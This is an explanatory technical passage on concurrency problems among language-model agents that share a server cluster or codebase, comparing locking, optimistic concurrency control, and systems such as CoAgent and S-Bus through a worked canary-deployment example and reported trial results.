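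Human programmers have similar trouble. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. The studies count different things, but they provide no clear evidence that two copies of the same agent conflict more often than two people do.

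## Agents acting on one live server cluster

Agents that manage a live server cluster, a group of machines that run a service together, all change the same system, and each change takes effect immediately. They usually can't work on private copies and merge them later, as coding agents can with a program. *CoAgent* reports a case in which two agents spoiled a job on a real cluster although each did its own task correctly.

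The cluster runs several programs called deployments, each from an image, which is a packaged version of its software. A faulty update has put the wrong image on three deployments, geo, profile and reservation. Agent A has to find every deployment with the wrong image and restore the right one. Agent B has to prepare a canary, a trial copy of geo that will later serve a small share of users. B reads which image geo uses and creates a new deployment, geo-canary, with the same image.

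| Second | Action | geo's image | Canary's image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 4.5 | A lists the deployments and finds three with the wrong image | Bad | None yet |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | Bad | None yet |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary with the image it read | Bad | Bad |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three deployments it found | Good | Bad |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident. No alarm went off because the canary had no running copies yet. It would have started serving users with the bad image at the next release.

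### Serializability

If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had finished first, A would have found the canary, a fourth deployment with the wrong image, and repaired it. The canary gets the right image in both orders, so running the agents one after the other could not have produced the actual result.

A run is serializable if it has the same result as running the same agents one after another in some order. Any order will do, even if different orders lead to different results. Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976) explain in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* that if each task leaves the data in a valid state when it runs alone, so does any serializable combination of the tasks. Designers can then check each task separately and ignore the many ways the tasks' steps could interleave.

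Comparing a result with every possible order soon becomes impractical, since ten agents can run in 3.6 million different orders. It is quicker to work out which agents must come before which others. B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must come before A. But A listed the deployments before B added one, so A must also come before B, and no order satisfies both requirements. If the requirements don't form a cycle, some order satisfies them all, and the run is serializable.

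### Separate things to write

Agent A changed only existing deployments and Agent B only created a new one, so they never wrote to the same object. Separating writes this way prevents lost updates, but an agent can still read stale data.

In Yang and colleagues' example of a lost update, two agents improve different functions in the same file, utils.py, and the agent that saves last overwrites the other's improvement. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance. Giving each agent its own files would prevent this kind of fault.

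In the stale read example, agent A is writing main.py, which uses the function f_A from utils.py. While A reasons, agent B renames the function to func_A. A then saves main.py with the old name, and the program fails because f_A no longer exists, even though each agent wrote only to its own file.

Dividing resources among agents prevents stale reads only if no agent can read anything that another might change. Eswaran and colleagues considered such a division and abandoned it because it is usually impossible to tell in advance what a task will use. The problem is worse with language models, which often search a whole project or list a whole cluster before they start.

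The canary is also what database researchers call a phantom, a new item that appears after an agent has searched for items of that kind. Even if A had locked every deployment on its list, B could still have added the canary. A would have needed to lock the whole category of deployments, including any that didn't exist yet.

### Two-phase locking

Eswaran and colleagues showed that locks guarantee serializability if every agent follows a rule about when to release them. *CoAgent* tested one form of this locking.

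1. Before reading something, it takes a shared lock, which other readers can hold at the same time. Before changing something, it takes an exclusive lock, which keeps everyone else out.
2. If another agent's lock is in the way, it waits.
3. Once it has released any lock, it takes no new ones.

The third step gives two-phase locking its name, since each agent first collects locks and then releases them. To see why it is necessary, suppose two stored numbers must always be equal, and both start at 100. Ana adds 100 to each, and Ben doubles each. If Ana changes the left number and releases it, Ben can double both numbers before she changes the right one. The left number then ends at 400 and the right one at 300. Under two-phase locking, Ana must lock the right number before she releases the left one, so Ben can't double both numbers between her two changes.

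The general proof orders the agents by when each first releases a lock. If Ben uses something after Ana has changed it, she must have released it before he locked it. He was still taking locks, so he had not released any yet, and her first release came before his. Whenever one agent must come before another, its first release is also earlier, so these requirements can't form a circle.

In the canary task, locking prevented the wrong result but caused a deadlock. Both agents began by reading much of the cluster and kept the shared locks they took to read it. B couldn't create the canary because A had a shared lock on the whole range of deployments, and A couldn't repair geo because B had a shared lock on it. After about 16 seconds, each was waiting for the other. The system made B release its locks and start again, and B then had to wait until A finished. The two tasks took 53.1 seconds, compared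 with 50.2 when the agents worked one after the other.

An agent should also keep its locks on anything it has changed until its task ends, because the system may not be able to undo the change once other agents have used it. These locks cause little delay when a database task takes milliseconds, but an agent may reason for minutes while others wait for the resources it has locked.

### Optimistic concurrency control

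Optimistic concurrency control, which Cursor tried with its coding agents, avoids this waiting. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) divides each task into three phases.

1. In the read phase, the agent reads whatever it needs and makes its changes on private copies. The system records what it reads.
2. In the validation phase, the system checks whether any other agent has changed one of those things since the task began.
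3. If not, the private copies replace the originals in the write phase. Otherwise the agent discards its work and starts again.

The run is serializable in the order the tasks pass the check, because everything a task has read is still current when it passes.

Kung and Robinson designed the method for tasks that rarely conflict. If two tasks each use one of 1,000 items at random, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they use the same one. They also assumed that very long read phases would be rare, since the system can keep only a limited record of past changes to check against. If a task keeps failing, the system can prevent starvation by locking the whole database while that task tries again.

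Language-model agents don't fit these assumptions. Suppose other agents make changes at random times, every ten minutes on average, to something a task has read. A database task that takes five milliseconds then fails its check about once in 120,000 runs, but an agent that reasons for five minutes fails 39% of the time. If the agent has read three times as many things, it fails 78% of the time and needs 4.5 tries on average.

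In the canary task, B read the whole cluster at the start, so all three of A's repairs conflicted with that read. B threw away about 32 seconds of work and started again, although only the canary's image was wrong. The two tasks took 63.7 seconds.

The method is also difficult to use here because it relies on private copies. An agent debugging a live cluster has no second cluster to test a change on, so it has to apply the change to the live one to find out what it does.

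### CoAgent's remedy

A language model, unlike an ordinary database program, can judge whether a change affects its task and then repair only the affected part. CoAgent therefore notifies agents of conflicts instead of making them wait or start over.

1. Before the agents start, the system fixes an order, for example A before B. The agents work at the same time, but the final result must match this order.
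2. Agents act only through tools that declare what they read and what they change. When an agent reads something, it gets the version left by the agents before it in the order, without any changes by those after it.
3. Changes take effect on the cluster immediately.
4. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, the system sends the later agent a notice with the new value. That agent decides what to repair, if anything.
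5. If two changes to the same thing arrive in the wrong order, the system can undo the one that came too early and apply both in the right order.

With A ordered before B, A's list of deployments was correct to omit the canary, because in that order A should finish before B creates it. Only B's reading of geo was outdated. When CoAgent ran the task, A's repair reached geo after 15.7 seconds, and B got a notice. B read geo again, concluded that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected it with one command, finishing 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The two tasks took 32.8 seconds, one second more than with no coordination.

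Without a fixed order among the agents, notices can cause a livelock. Suppose x and y both start at 16. A has to set x to half of y, and B has to set y to half of x. Both read 16 and write 8. Each then gets a notice of the other's change and writes 4, then 2, and so on without end. If A comes first in the order, it writes 8 and gets no notices from B. B gets a notice that x is now 8, sets y to 4 and stops. The result is the same as running A and then B.

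The undo in step 5 matters when a change depends on the previous value. Suppose a count starts at 10, A should add 1, and B should then double it. If B acts first, the count becomes 20, and A's late addition would make it 21. CoAgent restores the 10, adds A's 1, and then doubles the result to get 22. If B had instead set the count to a fixed number, CoAgent would skip A's late change, since B would have overwritten it.

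Before acting, each tool saves what it needs to undo the action. For example, a tool that deletes a database copies the database first. E-mails and payments can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them back until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

Agents usually control servers with free-form commands, which don't declare what they will do. CoAgent adds an agent that builds tools on request and can read the cluster but not change it. Over 71 maintenance tasks, it built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, and all 12 had a working undo. Agents completed 63 of the tasks with these tools, compared with 45 using free-form commands. CoAgent attributes the gain to the tool list, which gave agents hints about what to check. Only one agent worked on each task, so the experiment did not test coordination.

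### Ten workloads designed to conflict

The researchers took five office tasks and five server-maintenance tasks from existing tests and gave each a second task designed to conflict with it. They ran each pair ten times with every method, using the model DeepSeek v4 flash. A trial passed if the result matched the outcome of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

| Method | Time for the canary task | Right image at the end | Average speed on all ten workloads |
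| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 |

Without coordination, the agents passed only 13% of trials. Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial, which used up nearly all the time that working in parallel could have saved. The optimistic method led to 0.95 restarts per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents serially. *CoAgent* reports that its own method used 1.15 times as many tokens as serial execution, with a pass rate within 5% of the serial rate.

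Pairs of tasks that always conflict are the worst case for the optimistic method. If conflicts were rare, agents would seldom restart, and the method would be almost as fast as working without coordination. The trials also had only two agents each, and the canary task took about a minute at most, so they provide little evidence about large teams or work that lasts for hours.

### What the remedy assumes

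CoAgent's proof of serializability assumes that each agent would succeed if it worked alone, that the tools' declarations are accurate, that agents read every notice before they act again, and that they respond to each notice correctly.

In five of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent got a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. These errors would add up in a longer project. If an agent has a 5% chance of misjudging each important notice, independently of the others, it has a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right and a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. The researchers expect stronger models to make fewer such errors.

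The notices must also arrive. CoAgent attaches them to the results of an agent's tool calls and doesn't let an agent finish while a notice is waiting, so a late notice only delays the end of the task. If a notice were lost without the system detecting it, B would leave the bad image in place and the original fault would return. The system could repeat each notice until the agent confirms it, because these agents, unlike the two generals, can wait for a confirmation. If an agent has crashed, though, the others would need a timeout, which carries the same risk of a wrong guess as in a lock service. All the trials ran on a single server, so they didn't test the method on an unreliable network.

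An undo also can't reverse what happened in the meantime. The canary had the wrong image for a while, which did no harm because it had no users. If it had been serving customers, some of them would have used faulty software even though the final state was correct. *Atomix* (2026), which describes another system for controlling agents' tools, points out that returning an agent's memory to an earlier state doesn't unsend an e-mail or cancel a booking.

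A decision may depend on information outside the system. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that checks a supplier's certificate before it places an order. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent reasons, the certificate file doesn't change, so the database accepts the order as serializable. The paper's system lists the conditions an order depends on and keeps them fixed until the database has stored the order. In tests, a prototype blocked all the injected faults and added about three milliseconds per order. The system can't protect a condition that is missing from the list.

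### Working out what an agent has read

In *S-Bus*, the server records which version of each shared note an agent has fetched, rather than relying on declarations. When the agent saves its own note, the server rejects the change if any other note the agent has fetched now has a newer version. The agent then has to read the new version and try again.

In the paper's example, four agents work on one software bug. Two of them read a note saying that the project uses the database PostgreSQL, and another agent then switches the project to SQLite. Without the check, the first two would save work for the wrong database, and nobody would get an error message.

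In tests of S-Bus, each agent in a group of four designed one part of a data-processing system. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another agent's part, compared with none of 638 with the check on. The design guarantees that no save will do so, but as a result the server rejected about 15 attempts for every 16 that succeeded.

Many outdated readings may be harmless. In another S-Bus test, a language model rated the agents' combined work equally coherent whether they had read current or outdated notes. The check did harm when all the agents wrote to one shared text. With the check, every text contradicted itself, compared with 86% without it, because S-Bus kept every agent's contribution even when they disagreed.

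The server also misses information that an agent remembers from earlier in its conversation. Of the notes they relied on, agents fetched only 26% during the same step. Keeping the record for a whole session covers more notes, but by the paper's estimate it still covers less than 70% of those that actually influenced the agents.

S-Bus would probably not have caught the canary fault. When B created the canary, geo still had the bad image, so B's information was current. When A made its repairs, no other agent had changed the deployments on A's list, and S-Bus doesn't check for newly created items. Two-phase locking, optimistic concurrency control and CoAgent all catch the fault because they keep a record of each agent's reads until its whole task is over.

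Khan, who also built S-Bus, wrote a detector for stale reads that counts a read only if the newer value differs from the one the agent read. Khan has a computer-checked proof that the detector flags every such case and no others. The detector found stale reads in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, but Khan designed the first and last workloads to produce those extremes.

Khan also measured how often the newer value would have changed the agent's decision. This ranged from never, for an agent that worked independently, to always, for one that assessed other agents' work. The result supports CoAgent's choice to let the agent judge each conflict, since restarting the independent agent would only have wasted its work.

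### Coordination failures as concurrency problems

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures researchers blame on poor communication between agents are really concurrency problems like these. They want designers to build in protection from the start. Their claim covers only agents that share something they can change.

In a system called CAID, coding agents succeeded 63.3% of the time when each had a separate copy of the code. When they shared one copy without protection, they succeeded 55.5% of the time, less often than a single agent (57.2%).

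Their estimate of the problem's frequency has weaker support. They attribute the 36.9% of failures that one survey calls "inter-agent misalignment" to stale reads and inconsistent information. Khan considers the failures in such surveys to be of other kinds, such as agents repeating steps. He says concurrency faults hardly appear in these surveys because current tests rarely make agents compete for shared data. Nobody has rerun the surveyed tasks with concurrency control to see how many of the failures would disappear.

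Yang and colleagues also answer four objections, one of which is that better models will avoid conflicts by themselves. They reply that as a team grows, a conflict becomes almost certain however good the model is. If each pair of agents has a 1% chance of a conflict, ten agents have a 36% chance of at least one, and 50 agents are nearly certain to have one. But a better model can lower the chance for each pair, as when Anthropic's newer models hardly touched each other's files. A more careful agent might also have repaired the canary when it turned up in the final check.

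Yang and colleagues argue that it is not enough for all copies of the data to end up identical, as they do in CodeCRDT, because identical copies can all be wrong. In the S-Bus test, for example, keeping every agent's work produced texts that contradicted themselves.

They call git branches, automated tests and similar tools good starting points, but disagree with those who say these already solve the problem. Agents still need the tools in a form they can use, with clear rules for checking and undoing work.

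The remaining objection, that ordinary database methods are good enough, is harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues reply that blocking or repeating an agent's reasoning is far too wasteful, and the CoAgent trials support this. But in Khan's tests, a method that checks for conflicts when an agent saves increased token use by about 8% on one workload and had no clear effect on the others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results probably differ because a conflict destroyed more work in the CoAgent trials, where a restart repeated a whole task. Khan's agents saved after each step and had to repeat only that step. Saving more often reduces the work repeated after a restart, but an agent that stops tracking its earlier reads after each save can still produce the canary fault.
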